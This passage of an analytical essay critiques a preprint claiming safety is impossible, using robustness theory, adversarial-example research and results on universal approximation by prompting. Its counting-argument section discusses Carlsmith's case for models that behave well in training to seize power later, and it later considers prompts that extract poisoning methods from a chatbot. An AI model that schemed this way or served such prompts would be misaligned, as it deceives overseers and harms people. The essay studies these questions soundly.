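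We can't infer from a simulation of linear policies how common safe settings are in a large network. They could be extremely rare, since a policy that must satisfy a thousand independent conditions, each with an even chance, passes about once in 10^301 draws. That probability is still above zero, and although random search would be hopeless, training could still find a safe setting.

### The count of 1 in 2^(2^m)

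Yao also counts policies directly. With m yes-or-no inputs there are 2^m possible combinations, and a policy can answer yes or no to each, so there are 2^(2^m) policies. If exactly one of them is safe, the safe share is 1 in 65,536 for four inputs and about 1 in 10^308 for ten.

The same count applies to every other function. With four inputs, the function that reports whether at least three of them are "yes" is also one of 65,536 possible functions. A correct recogniser of handwritten digits is one of a vastly larger number, but networks learn to recognise digits very well, though not perfectly. If training could not find a safe policy because there are so many possible functions, it could not find any useful policy either.

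This argument depends heavily on the assumption that only one policy is safe. Suppose instead that safety requires the answer "no" for three particular combinations of the four inputs and allows either answer for the other thirteen. Then 8,192 policies are safe, or one in eight. The fraction of policies that are safe depends on how many input combinations safety constrains, which can't be determined from the total number of policies.

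### Trained networks are not random draws

Drawing a network's parameters at random is different from drawing a function at random. Consider a single unit with two yes-or-no inputs that outputs 1 when b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. There are 16 possible functions of these inputs, two of which are constant, so a function drawn at random has a 12.5% chance of being constant. If we instead draw b, w₁ and w₂ independently from a standard normal distribution, the unit is constant about 55% of the time (by a solid-angle calculation).

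Larger networks can show a similar bias. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, drew random parameters for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs. About 3 × 10^38 functions of such inputs exist, but the networks computed simple ones far more often than complicated ones. The strength of the bias depends on the activation function and the scale of the random weights, so it can't be assumed for every network.

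Training then moves the parameters towards settings that fit the data, which makes the result even less like a random function. This matters for a wider dispute about counting arguments in AI safety. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a counting argument about models that behave well in training only to gain power later. The argument is that many different goals would lead a model to do this, so the possibility that training produces such a model deserves substantial weight.

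Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same kind of reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. Suppose a network with four yes-or-no inputs has seen the right answers for ten of the sixteen combinations. Sixty-four functions fit those answers, and only one is right on the other six. If all 64 were equally likely, the network would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting everything right. Real networks often do much better than such counts suggest, because training favours some of the functions that fit over others.

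This defeats the argument that simply counts functions, but a more careful argument could weight each function by how readily training finds it, and unintended functions might still outweigh the intended ones. Simple functions aren't necessarily safe. The pump controller that always outputs 50 millilitres an hour computes a constant, and hardly any function is simpler than that.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao describes real-world safety as a large collection of arbitrary rules, such as laws and taboos, that nobody can compress into a short description. Yao also claims that these rules contain more information than any feasible network can store, but gives no estimate of either quantity. Even without this claim, Yao's description makes a bias towards simplicity worrying. If the pharmacy chatbot's training data contain no questions about poisons, "answer every question" fits them as well as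 "answer every question except those about poisons" and is the simpler rule.

In other cases the bias helps. If the chatbot refuses such questions in the data, a rule of refusing them every day is simpler than a rule of refusing them every day except the thirteenth of the month.

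## Do real tasks or larger networks force instability?

In the second step, Yao claims that real tasks force models to be unstable, relying on adversarial examples and the Fisher information matrix. Yao also gives formulas under which instability grows with network size, whatever the task. The objections to these formulas again come from checking the preprint, but other researchers have studied adversarial examples closely, and some have found tasks on which accuracy and stability conflict.

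### Adversarial examples and the correct answer

Suppose an image recogniser correctly labels a photograph "cat". An attacker then changes each pixel by at most 3% of the range from black to white, which a person would barely notice, and the recogniser labels the photograph "lorry". The picture still shows a cat, so the function that the task requires has the same value for both versions, and only the recogniser's output changes. This instability comes from the model, not the task, and a model that had learned the task better would not have it.

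Yao therefore can't use such adversarial examples to prove that the task's correct answers change abruptly. If the correct answer had changed along with the model's, the model would be right, and the altered input would not be an adversarial example.

Some tasks require abrupt changes in output. The answer to "is this whole number even?" flips each time the number goes up by one, and adding the word "not" to a contract can reverse the right advice about it. A model that does these tasks well has to be sensitive to these small changes in input. This sensitivity is correct behaviour, so it should not count as a catastrophic failure.

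A better argument for Yao's view is that adversarial examples transfer. An altered image that fools one network often fools another trained separately. Faults that many models share probably have a common cause, and the data are an obvious candidate. So we need to know whether a model can be both accurate and stable on real data.

### How far apart image classes lie

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this for four sets of images in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

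| Dataset | Change usually allowed to attackers | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

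These figures leave out a handful of bad examples, such as an SVHN image that appears more than once with conflicting labels. In all four sets, the classes are at least three times as far apart as the change an attacker is usually allowed to make.

Yang and colleagues proved that gaps like these make a stable and accurate classifier possible. Suppose two classes, A and B, are at least 2r apart. Give each input x the score

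f(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / 2r

and label it A if the score is positive. Moving x by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the Lipschitz constant of f is at most 1/r. The score is at least 1 on every member of A and at most −1 on every member of B. An attacker therefore has to move an image by at least r to change its label. For the CIFAR-10 training images r is 0.106, more than three times the usual limit of 0.031.

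The score is a continuous function on a bounded domain, so by the universal approximation theorem some network stays within 0.5 of it everywhere. That network gives the right label after any change smaller than r/2, or 0.053. So the theorem that Yao's argument starts from guarantees that the architecture can represent a robust classifier for these images.

Finding an accurate and stable network by training is harder. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network labelled 93.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none of them under attack. Another network was trained with TRADES, a method that penalises a network for changing its output near the training images. It labelled 48.6% correctly under attack, but only 84.5% without an attack. These results are from 2020, so they don't show how large the gap is today.

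Yang and colleagues blamed the training methods, because the robust networks did much better on their training images than on new ones. With TRADES, ordinary accuracy was 98.9% on the training images, about 14 points higher than on the test images. When they added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, accuracy under attack rose to 52.3% and ordinary accuracy rose very slightly.

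The gaps were measured on samples, so they don't rule out rare pairs of images from different classes that lie much closer together. Yang and colleagues also warned that tidy benchmarks can create a false sense of security, and that attackers could try much more than small pixel changes.

### Tasks on which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task that no classifier can do both very accurately and robustly. Each input belongs to class +1 or class −1 with equal probability. Its first feature equals the class 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each remaining feature is only weakly correlated with the class, because it is the class multiplied by a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

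Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the average from around 0.03 to around −0.03, and a classifier that uses the average is then wrong about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, since a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

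Tsipras and colleagues proved that every highly accurate classifier for this task is fragile. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the first feature contradicts the weak ones, and the weak ones are nearly always right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can get at most a fifth of these inputs wrong, so it must agree with the weak features in at least four fifths of them. After the attack, 95% of inputs look exactly like these, but now the first feature is right. The classifier therefore gets at most a fifth of them right, or 19% of all inputs. For a classifier with 96% accuracy, this limit is 76% of all inputs.

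This result holds only if the first feature is imperfect and the attacker can change each feature by at least 2η, the distance between the class averages. Yang and colleagues replied that the classes in this task overlap, whereas the image classes they measured are separated by much more than attackers can usually change an image.

The task may still explain why robust training reduces accuracy on real images. Tsipras and colleagues pointed out that, even where a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from weak, fragile features that robust training stops them from using. In their experiments, robust training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training images, particularly on MNIST, but reduced it when there were many. Reliance on weak features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained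 on different samples would learn to use the same features.

The relevant comparison for Yao's argument is between the two classifiers. The robust one is about five percentage points less accurate, but most people would still call a classifier with 95% accuracy useful. The fragile one's score changes gradually. If every feature changes by 0.06, the average changes by at most 0.06, so its Lipschitz constant is 1 when distance is measured by the largest change in any feature. Attacks still succeed because the two classes have nearly the same average.

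In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) identified another source of instability, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. Nearly all of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. If two classes each fill half of a sphere in 1,001 dimensions, their theorem implies that, for any classifier, at least one class has more than 99% of its points either misclassified or within 0.1 of a point that the classifier puts in the other class. (The distance from a pole to the equator is 1.57.) According to *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), similar results hold for balls and cubes that a classifier divides into a few sizeable classes.

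Shafahi and colleagues define an adversarial example more loosely than usual, as any nearby point that the classifier puts in a different class, even if that class is correct. By this definition, a perfect classifier for the two half-spheres has adversarial examples almost everywhere, because almost every point is close to the other class. This task does force the instability that Yao describes, so the question is whether real tasks resemble it.

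The theorem only meaningfully limits robustness if the classes are spread out. Real images are highly concentrated, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and this matters more than the number of pixels. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels does not change the limit on robustness, as long as the allowed change to the image grows in proportion. In their experiments, classifiers for CIFAR-10 were much easier to fool than classifiers for enlarged digits with about the same number of pixel values. They attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images.

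The way one measures distance also matters. For images in a cube, with the distance that Yang and colleagues used and a change of 0.031, the main formula puts the probability of an error or an adversarial example at no less than about −4, which is no information at all. (A tighter version can be informative when a class takes up a very small part of the cube.)

Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance. They still suspected that the limits for complex images might be much worse than people intuitively expect. They discuss letting the classifier answer "I don't know" as a way around these limits. An attacker could still push images into that category, making the classifier less useful, but in many applications refusing to answer is much safer than giving a wrong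 label.

### Counting bends

Yao's formulas don't depend on any task. They count every bend as a catastrophe, so a larger network has more catastrophes just because it has more units. But the number of bends in a function does not determine how steep it is.

A network with one input x between 0 and 1 can average a million units, from ReLU(x − 0.000001) and ReLU(x − 0.000002) up to ReLU(x − 1). Its graph has 10,000 bends in every interval of length 0.01, but the slope rises by only a millionth at each one. The slope starts at 0 and never exceeds 1, so moving the input by 0.01 moves the output by at most 0.01. The graph is almost indistinguishable from the smooth curve x²/2, and averaging two million such units would bring it even closer. The unstable pump controller, by contrast, has only two bends and a Lipschitz constant of 5,000.

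The formulas also have the wrong relationship to the size of the change. For a network of complexity C with d inputs, Yao puts the catastrophic share of the input space at no less than

1 − exp(−αC/δ^(d−1)), with α = ln 2/d!

where δ is the size of the change. When there are two or more inputs, this share rises as δ shrinks. It should fall or stay the same, because if some change smaller than 0.001 moves the output too far, then some change smaller than 0.01 does too.

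We can check Yao's formula on a single unit with two inputs. Suppose the unit switches on along a line through the centre of a disc of radius 1. About 12.7% of the disc is within 0.1 of the line and about 1.3% is within 0.01, but for C = 1 the formula gives 97% and almost 100%, respectively. Yao states the bound for large networks, but derives the safe limit C₀ by applying the bound to far less than one unit.

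With one input, the formula does not depend on δ, the size of the change. For the five-unit network that approximates x², it gives a catastrophic share of 97% for every δ, even though changing the input by δ never changes the network's output by more than 1.8δ.

The same error affects C₀, the upper limit in the Impossibility Sandwich. The preprint's limit is 0.00003 units for a δ of 0.001, and it would be about 0.0003 for a δ of 0.01. Stability against smaller changes is easier to achieve, yet the formula allows only a tenth of the complexity for the smaller δ. Limits this low would also rule out the million-unit network above, even though its output never moves further than its input.

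Yao's estimate that 43% of the input space is catastrophic for 100 units comes from a different formula, and the preprint gives two inconsistent versions of it. Both add a term for the lines along which units switch on and a term for the points where two lines cross. With two inputs, the theorem makes the line term proportional to δ² and the crossing term proportional to δ, but the worked example reverses them. The example must be right about this, because the area of a strip along a line is proportional to its width, and the area of a patch around a crossing to the square of its width.

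The two versions give very different results. Each term contains a constant that the preprint leaves unspecified. If the two constants are equal, each must be about 0.38 to give the example's 43%. With the same constants, the theorem's version gives almost 100%. When δ falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the example's version gives about 4%, so its share shrinks with δ, as it should. But this share only measures how much of the space is near a bend, and the function may be stable there.

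### The law of robustness

Yao also cites an observation that more capable models tend to be more vulnerable to adversarial examples. There is some evidence for this. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) reports that Su and colleagues compared 18 image-recognition architectures and found that the more accurate ones were more vulnerable.

However, comparing accuracy across different architectures does not isolate the effect of size. Borji (2022), in *Overparametrization improves robustness against adversarial attacks*, trained 26 small image networks with between about 10,000 and a million parameters. Accuracy under attack generally rose with the number of parameters and then levelled off, although some larger networks did worse than smaller ones. Part of the gain came from the larger networks' higher accuracy without an attack, but some of it remained after Borji adjusted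 for this.

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a theorem that may help explain why size helps. Suppose a network with p parameters is trained on n examples with d inputs each, and the labels are partly random, as when people have mislabelled some of the images. If the network fits the labels so closely that its error is below the noise level, it has memorised some of the randomness. Its Lipschitz constant is then, with high probability, at least of the order of √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor for how far the error is below the noise level.

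The MNIST training set has 60,000 images. Each has 784 pixels, but they vary in far fewer independent ways, so suppose the effective dimension is 15. Then nd, the number of images times the effective dimension, is 900,000. Dividing nd by the number of parameters and taking the square root gives 3 for a network with 100,000 parameters and about 0.95 for one with a million. This limit therefore allows the larger network to be more stable.

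The proof compares how many different functions a network can compute with how likely any one of them is to match the labels. Suppose the labels are +1 or −1 at random. In many dimensions, a stable function has nearly the same value at almost every input, so it is unlikely to match labels that keep switching. Any one function with Lipschitz constant L has a probability of at most about exp(−nd/L²) of matching all n labels. A network with p parameters can compute roughly e^p noticeably different functions, if we ignore logarithmic factors in the exponent. For one of these to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

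Fitting n examples takes only about n parameters, but fitting them stably takes about nd. In Yao's argument, a network becomes unsafe by growing too large, but under this law, a network that memorises noisy data can be unstable because it is too small. Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the limit is nearly the best possible, because when the training points are far enough apart, placing a smooth bump of the right height at each one takes only n(d + 1) parameters.

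Extra parameters do not guarantee stability. The universal law of robustness gives a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, and a large network's constant may be far above it. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) cites work by Bombari and colleagues in which one class of simple models remained fragile no matter how many parameters they had.

The law also applies only to models that memorise noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level avoids the law's conclusion. A small network that learns the real pattern without memorising the noise may therefore be stable.

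Another assumption, called isoperimetry, is that every stable function is nearly constant over most of the data. It holds, for example, for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, but may not hold for real images. Bubeck and Sellke called their application of the law to real datasets highly speculative. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as robustly trained networks had at the time.

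*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops this assumption and proves a weaker lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, of order √(n/p). For some data, about n parameters might therefore be enough for a stable fit. The paper also proves that a model that memorises noisy labels has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), however large the model is. As more points are added to a bounded space, some with different labels end up close together, and a function that fits them has to be steep between them.

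This comes closer to Yao's claim than any of the bounds on network size, because here the data make every model unstable. But the effect is weak unless the dataset is enormous or has very few dimensions. With 15 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 2 for 60,000 examples and reaches 10 only at 10^15 examples. Moreover, the instability comes from random errors in the labels, which a useful model doesn't need to reproduce.

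Several papers extended the law in 2026. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved it, again up to a logarithmic factor, for networks with one hidden layer and no limit on the size of the weights. In that setting the minimum is of the order of √(n/m), where m is the number of units.

Shmalo also proved a version that depends on the number of bends. If the function bends along k different lines (or their higher-dimensional equivalents), and k is no larger than n, then k + 1 replaces m. For 60,000 noisy examples, ignoring constants, the minimum is about 32 with 59 bends and about 3 with 5,999. Additional bends therefore make a stable fit possible in this theorem, whereas in Yao's formulas each one counts as another failure.

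Peter relaxed other assumptions and showed that, under extra conditions on the amount of data, the same rate holds for a wider class of distributions and for examples that depend on one another, such as successive states of a random process. Peter also covered networks with several outputs.

The original law doesn't apply directly to classifiers that return only a label, because their output jumps at the boundary between two classes and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) replaces that constant with the average distance from an input to the boundary. A classifier that memorises noisy labels can keep this distance large only if it comes from a large enough family of functions, so stability again requires more parameters.

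These theorems concern how closely a model fits its training data, while users care about errors on new inputs under attack. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two. The minimum of order n^(1/d) still holds for the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, but among functions with small errors it also depends on how large a change the attacker can make.

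### What the Fisher information matrix measures

Yao also cites the Fisher information matrix as evidence that tasks force instability. Its eigenvalues, which measure the response to parameter changes in different directions, are very unequal. Yao infers from this that small changes in "parameters or inputs" can cause massive changes in behaviour. But the responses to these two kinds of change can be very different, as a small model shows.

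Consider a model that predicts the cost of posting a parcel from its weight in grams, x₁, and the number of postal zones it crosses, x₂, both measured from their averages:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The parameters are w₁ and w₂. A small change in w₁ changes the prediction in proportion to the feature x₁, and a small change in x₁ changes it in proportion to w₁. The same holds for w₂ and x₂.

Suppose x₁ typically differs from its average by 1,000 grams and x₂ by one zone, the two are uncorrelated, and the prediction errors are normally distributed with variance 1. The Fisher information matrix then has eigenvalues 1,000,000 and 1 whatever the weights are, and their ratio of a million is in the range that Yao calls pathological. But the model's stability depends on the weights. If w₁ is 0.001 and w₂ is 1, its Lipschitz constant is almost exactly 1. If both weights are 0, its output never changes.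 If both are 5,000, it is extremely unstable.

The ratio even depends on the units. If we record the weight in kilograms and multiply w₁ by 1,000, every prediction stays the same, but both eigenvalues are now 1.

Yao also argues that very small eigenvalues make the "natural gradient" explode. This training rule multiplies the ordinary parameter adjustment by the inverse of the matrix, so small eigenvalues can lead to huge steps. The parameters stay fixed after training, however, so this does not show that the finished model responds abruptly to its inputs.

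In a deep network the two kinds of sensitivity are related, because both depend on how strongly the output responds to the first layer's units. A very large eigenvalue may therefore sometimes accompany instability, but testing for instability requires changing the inputs. Yang and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10, searching near each test image for the change that moved the output most relative to the size of the change. The ratio averaged about 426 for the ordinarily trained network and 13 for the one trained with TRADES, so most of the first network's instability came from its training rather than the task.

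## Can one trained network compute everything its architecture can represent?

To get from the family of networks in step 3 to the single system in step 4, Yao would have to show that one trained network can compute everything its architecture can represent. The universal approximation theorem doesn't show this, because the network it guarantees depends on the function being approximated.

### "Every" and "some"

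The theorem guarantees that each continuous function has a network close to it, but different functions may need different networks. Yao's conclusion requires a single network that is close to every function.

A network with fixed parameters cannot approximate every function its architecture can represent. For example, no single network can approximate both x² and 1 − x² to within 0.01 between 0 and 1. At x = 0 the first function is 0 and the second is 1, and no output is within 0.01 of both. In general, if two functions differ by more than 2ε at some input, no single network can be within ε of both.

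Training sets a network's parameters, which determine which of the architecture's possible functions it computes. For example, an architecture with five ReLU units can approximate x² with one setting of its parameters and 1 − x² with another. If training produces the setting for x², the trained network doesn't compute the other function, even though the architecture can still approximate it.

Unless the task requires an abrupt function, we can't infer anything about the parameter setting that training found from the fact that other settings would produce an abrupt network.

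### Safe functions belong to the family too

The theorem applies to harmless targets as well as harmful ones. If some continuous function does a task well and safely, the family contains networks that approximate it as closely as desired.

Suppose the rules for the drug pump allow at most 5 millilitres an hour, and at most 0.2 when the pressure reading is 0.5 or lower. A controller could set the flow to 0.1 at readings up to 0.5 and then raise it steadily to 4 at a reading of 1. This controller would treat high pressure and satisfy both rules, and its function has a Lipschitz constant of 7.8. Any network within 0.05 of this function at every reading also satisfies the rules, since its flow is at most 0.15 at low readings and at most 4.05 at high ones. Two ReLU units can represent the function exactly.

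This works because the target stays some distance from the limits. The five-unit network exceeded x², which the rule forbade, because its target lies exactly on the limit. A network that approximates a safe function is guaranteed to be safe only if the function's distance from the limits is larger than the network's error.

A safe and useful function is easy to write down for a pump, but nobody can write one down for a system that answers any question or runs a company. For such a system, the function may not even exist.

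Some people reply with an existence argument for an aligned superintelligence, meaning a system that far outperforms people and acts as they intend. Suppose a large team of wise and well-informed people could bring about good outcomes by reading and answering messages. If the messages are digital and limited in length, there are finitely many possible messages, so a table could list the team's reply to each. A finite circuit of logic gates can reproduce any finite table. A circuit that does as well as the team therefore exists as a mathematical object, and so does one that gives the best possible reply to every message.

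Critics object that the table is a superintelligence only if anything that achieves the best outcome counts as one. People who think superintelligence can't be aligned have other features in mind, such as the ability to explore and improve itself, and the argument doesn't show that a machine with those features can be safe.

The table is also impossible to build, because with 300 yes-or-no inputs it would have about 2 × 10^90 rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A much smaller machine might give the same replies, but a real machine takes time to compute and affects the world in ways besides its replies, such as by using power and giving off heat. Above all, the argument gives no method for finding the machine, or for recognising it if training happened to produce it.

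If an architecture can represent a function that is both capable and safe, that counts against the claim that capability and safety logically contradict each other. But a function the architecture can represent neither protects nor harms anyone unless training finds it.

### One network, many instructions

Yao's argument is better if it takes prompts into account. The same trained language model can translate a letter after one prompt and write a computer program after another. Its input has two parts, a prompt and some material to work on, and each fixed prompt gives a function of the material alone. There might therefore be one network that can compute every function when given the right prompt, which is what Yao's argument needs.

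For example, a simple procedure could take six numbers as its prompt, plot them as heights at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, join the points with straight lines, and return the height of the line at x. With the prompt 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64, 1, it computes the same approximation to x² as the five-unit network, and with 1, 0.96, 0.84, 0.64, 0.36, 0, it approximates 1 − x². If the prompt can contain more numbers, for points closer together, the same procedure can approximate every continuous function on the interval.

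Transformers can do something similar with an attention head, the component through which each position in a sequence gathers information from the others. The head gives every position a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and returns a weighted average of what the positions contain. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single head can approximate any continuous function when given a suitable prefix, a series of freely chosen vectors that the head processes along with the input. For functions from sequences to sequences, the number of layers needed grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, whereas the construction by Yun and colleagues, which used no prefix, needed exponentially many. More accurate approximations need longer prefixes, and the paper gives bounds on their length.

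*Ask, and it shall be given* similarly proves that a single transformer of finite size can compute any computable function when given the right prompt, so prompting is Turing-complete. This transformer also achieves nearly the same complexity bounds as the class of all transformers of any size. Prompt length must be unbounded, because there are infinitely many computable functions and only finitely many prompts up to any given length.

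Petrov, Torr and Bibi choose the weights in their proof, which requires only that the weights stay fixed while the prefix changes. The weights need not come from training, although "pretrained" in the paper's title suggests a model like the ones behind today's chatbots. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, point out that this result and several like it rely on particular weights, which training may never find or even approach. The proof that prompting is Turing-complete also shows only that a suitable transformer exists, not that any model in use is one.

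### Prompting a network that nobody trained

Hsu and Lai avoided special weights by drawing all of their transformer's weights at random and never training them. The transformer converts the input into a vector, passes it through one attention layer with a single head, and outputs a number. They proved that, with probability 1, the weights allow a suitable prompt for every function in a broad class, including every function with a finite Lipschitz constant. The prompt is "soft", meaning that it is made of vectors instead of words. It depends on the function and the random weights, but not on the input at which the function is evaluated.

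The proof makes the attention head imitate a standard statistical method, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. Given n examples, each a point xᵢ with a value yᵢ, the method estimates the function at x by averaging the values. The weight of each example is proportional to

exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

so nearby examples count most, and the bandwidth h determines how quickly the weights fall with distance.

An attention head also computes an average with exponential weights, so Hsu and Lai could match the two formulas term by term. Each token of the prompt stands for one example, and they find the token by solving a system of linear equations. One set of equations gives the example the correct weight at every x, and another equation sets the token's value to yᵢ. The system always has a solution if a certain matrix made from the network's weights has full rank, which is true with probability 1 when the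 weights are random.

The head also gives some weight to the input itself, which leaves one unwanted term. Hsu and Lai suppress this term by adding a constant β to the exponents of all the prompt tokens. With β = 10, it shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the other terms.

Suppose the six examples are the points 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 with their squares, and h is 0.1. At x = 0.5, the examples at 0.4 and 0.6 each get about 49% of the weight, those at 0.2 and 0.8 get about 0.9% each, and the other two get almost none. The estimate is 0.26, and the true value is 0.25. If we replace each square in the prompt with 1 minus that square, the same random network returns 0.74. In both cases, the network's only information about the function comes from the six examples in its prompt.

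Greater accuracy requires more examples, and therefore more tokens. For functions with a finite Lipschitz constant on a domain of d dimensions, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(2+d)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving this error takes about 2.8 times as many tokens in one dimension and 64 times as many in ten.

*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that far fewer tokens can be enough in an eight-layer transformer whose first layer uses a specially designed activation function. But a short soft prompt can still contain a lot of information, because each of its numbers can have arbitrarily many digits. A prompt of fixed length needs more and more digits as the error shrinks towards zero. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so in practice such a prompt can only reduce the error so far.

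The prompt also determines how stable the network is, which is what "safe" means in Yao's proof. Suppose the random transformer's prompt has two tokens, one specifying 5 millilitres an hour at a pressure reading of 0.45 and the other specifying zero at 0.55. The steepest slope of the output between those readings is 0.125/h², where h is the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 0.1 gives a slope of 12.5. Matching the unstable pump controller's Lipschitz constant of 5,000 requires a bandwidth of 0.005. The prompt then has to produce numbers of about 20,000 inside the attention layer, instead of about 50. The same network can therefore be stable under one prompt and unstable under another. Limiting the prompt's length and the size of its entries limits how unstable the network can become.

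Hsu and Lai's result makes the repaired argument much less alarming. A network with random weights has learned nothing and can't answer questions about chemistry, but it can still be a universal approximator through its prompt. This kind of universality therefore doesn't depend on anything dangerous that a model has learned.

### How far these results cover real language models

A trained model might also satisfy the rank condition in its attention layer. However, Hsu and Lai's proof is for a network with one layer, and language models have dozens. The proof also requires soft prompts, which can hold much more information than the words chatbot users type. A single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds up to 65,536 bits, about four times as much as a 1,000-token text prompt.

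In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Universal In-context Approximation*, Petrov (2025) also proves that neither a prompt nor a prefix can change the pattern of attention a model has learned to apply to the user's material. Suppose an attention head gives one word three times the weight of another. A prefix may take 20% of the total, leaving the two words with 60% and 20%, but the first still gets three times as much as the second. Within that head, the prefix can only add a bias to the output.

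This is compatible with the result that a single head is universal, though the two seem to conflict. Petrov explains that the prefix achieves universality without changing how the head attends to the material, because attention can itself approximate smooth functions to any precision. Hsu and Lai's prompt does the same by storing the examples that the head averages. The thesis also shows that the bias can draw out skills the model acquired in training. Someone who wants to misuse a chatbot would probably find this more practical than writing an entire function into the prompt.

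Petrov shows that recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry a summary forward, can also be universal through prompts. The proof uses a compiler that turns ordinary step-by-step programs into the network's parameters, so here too the weights are designed for the purpose. Petrov says that prompting can be as expressive as retraining "from a representational standpoint", meaning in principle.

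*On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?*, a survey from December 2025, treats prompting for discrete functions, such as functions from text to text, as an open area. This may overstate the gap, since the proof that prompting is Turing-complete concerns computable functions, and Petrov's thesis deals with token sequences in recurrent networks. But both results use specially constructed networks. There is some experimental evidence for networks that nobody designed. Hsu and Lai report that Wang and Lin got randomly initialised transformers to memorise finite datasets by tuning only the prompt. None of these results shows that an ordinary language model, trained on text and prompted in words, is universal.

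### Where the information comes from

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot did turn out to be universal through its prompt. Some prompt would then make it print a method for poisoning someone without detection. How dangerous this is depends on how much of the method the user has to put into the prompt. (This objection is a derivation, not a published reply to Yao.)

Apart from its limited memory, an ordinary laptop is a universal computer. It can run any program, including one that prints the poisoner's method, but it doesn't come with that program. Whoever writes the program has to know the method already. Similarly, nobody can write the prompt for Hsu and Lai's random transformer without knowing values of the function it is supposed to compute.

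A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens carries at most about 15,600 bits. Ordinary English carries far less, since most sequences of tokens are nonsense.

This also limits how many functions one network can compute. There are about 2^15,610 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Fourteen yes-or-no inputs have 16,384 combinations, so there are 2^16,384 functions that answer yes or no to each combination. If the network always gives the same answer to the same prompt and input, each prompt produces at most one of these functions, so prompts can produce fewer than one in 10^233 of them, whatever the weights are. A fixed network can be universal only if its prompts can grow without limit, and most functions then need a prompt that contains about as much information as a complete table of their values.

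The same kind of counting can show that an answer did not come from the user. Suppose the poisoner's method contains 10,000 bits that the user doesn't know, even after the best possible compression, and the chatbot prints it in response to a 20-token request. The request carries at most 312 bits, so at least 9,688 bits must have come from somewhere else. Repeated attempts hardly change this, because testers who recognise the one good answer among 3,000 add at most about 12 bits by choosing it.

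The missing information may be in the weights, where training on text that describes poisons can put it. Eight billion 16-bit parameters can hold 128 billion bits, about eight million times as much as the 1,000-token prompt. This figure is a storage limit and doesn't measure knowledge, since random weights take up just as many bits but contain nothing about poisons. If the chatbot can search the web or read files, the information may also come from there.

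A system can also help users by working out what follows from information they already have, even though this adds no information in the formal sense. The product of two large primes determines both primes, but a person who has only the product may be unable to find them. Similarly, a program's source code determines where its security flaws are, but finding them can take an expert weeks.

A universal computer can in principle find anything that a program can recognise, by trying every possible string in order until one passes the test. The instructions for this search are short, but at a billion tries a second, going through every 100-bit key would take about 40 trillion years. Useful searches are faster because they try likely candidates first. Picking those candidates takes skill, which a universal network has only if somebody writes it into the prompt or training has put it into the weights.

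Some harmful instructions take very little information to specify. "Always order 50 millilitres an hour" fits into a dozen tokens, and if the pump's controller obeyed prompts, anyone who could prompt it could hurt a patient. This danger comes from the controller's access to the pump. A simple dial that went up to 50 would be just as dangerous, and a valve that never let through more than 5 millilitres an hour would limit the flow whether a dial or a network controlled the pump.

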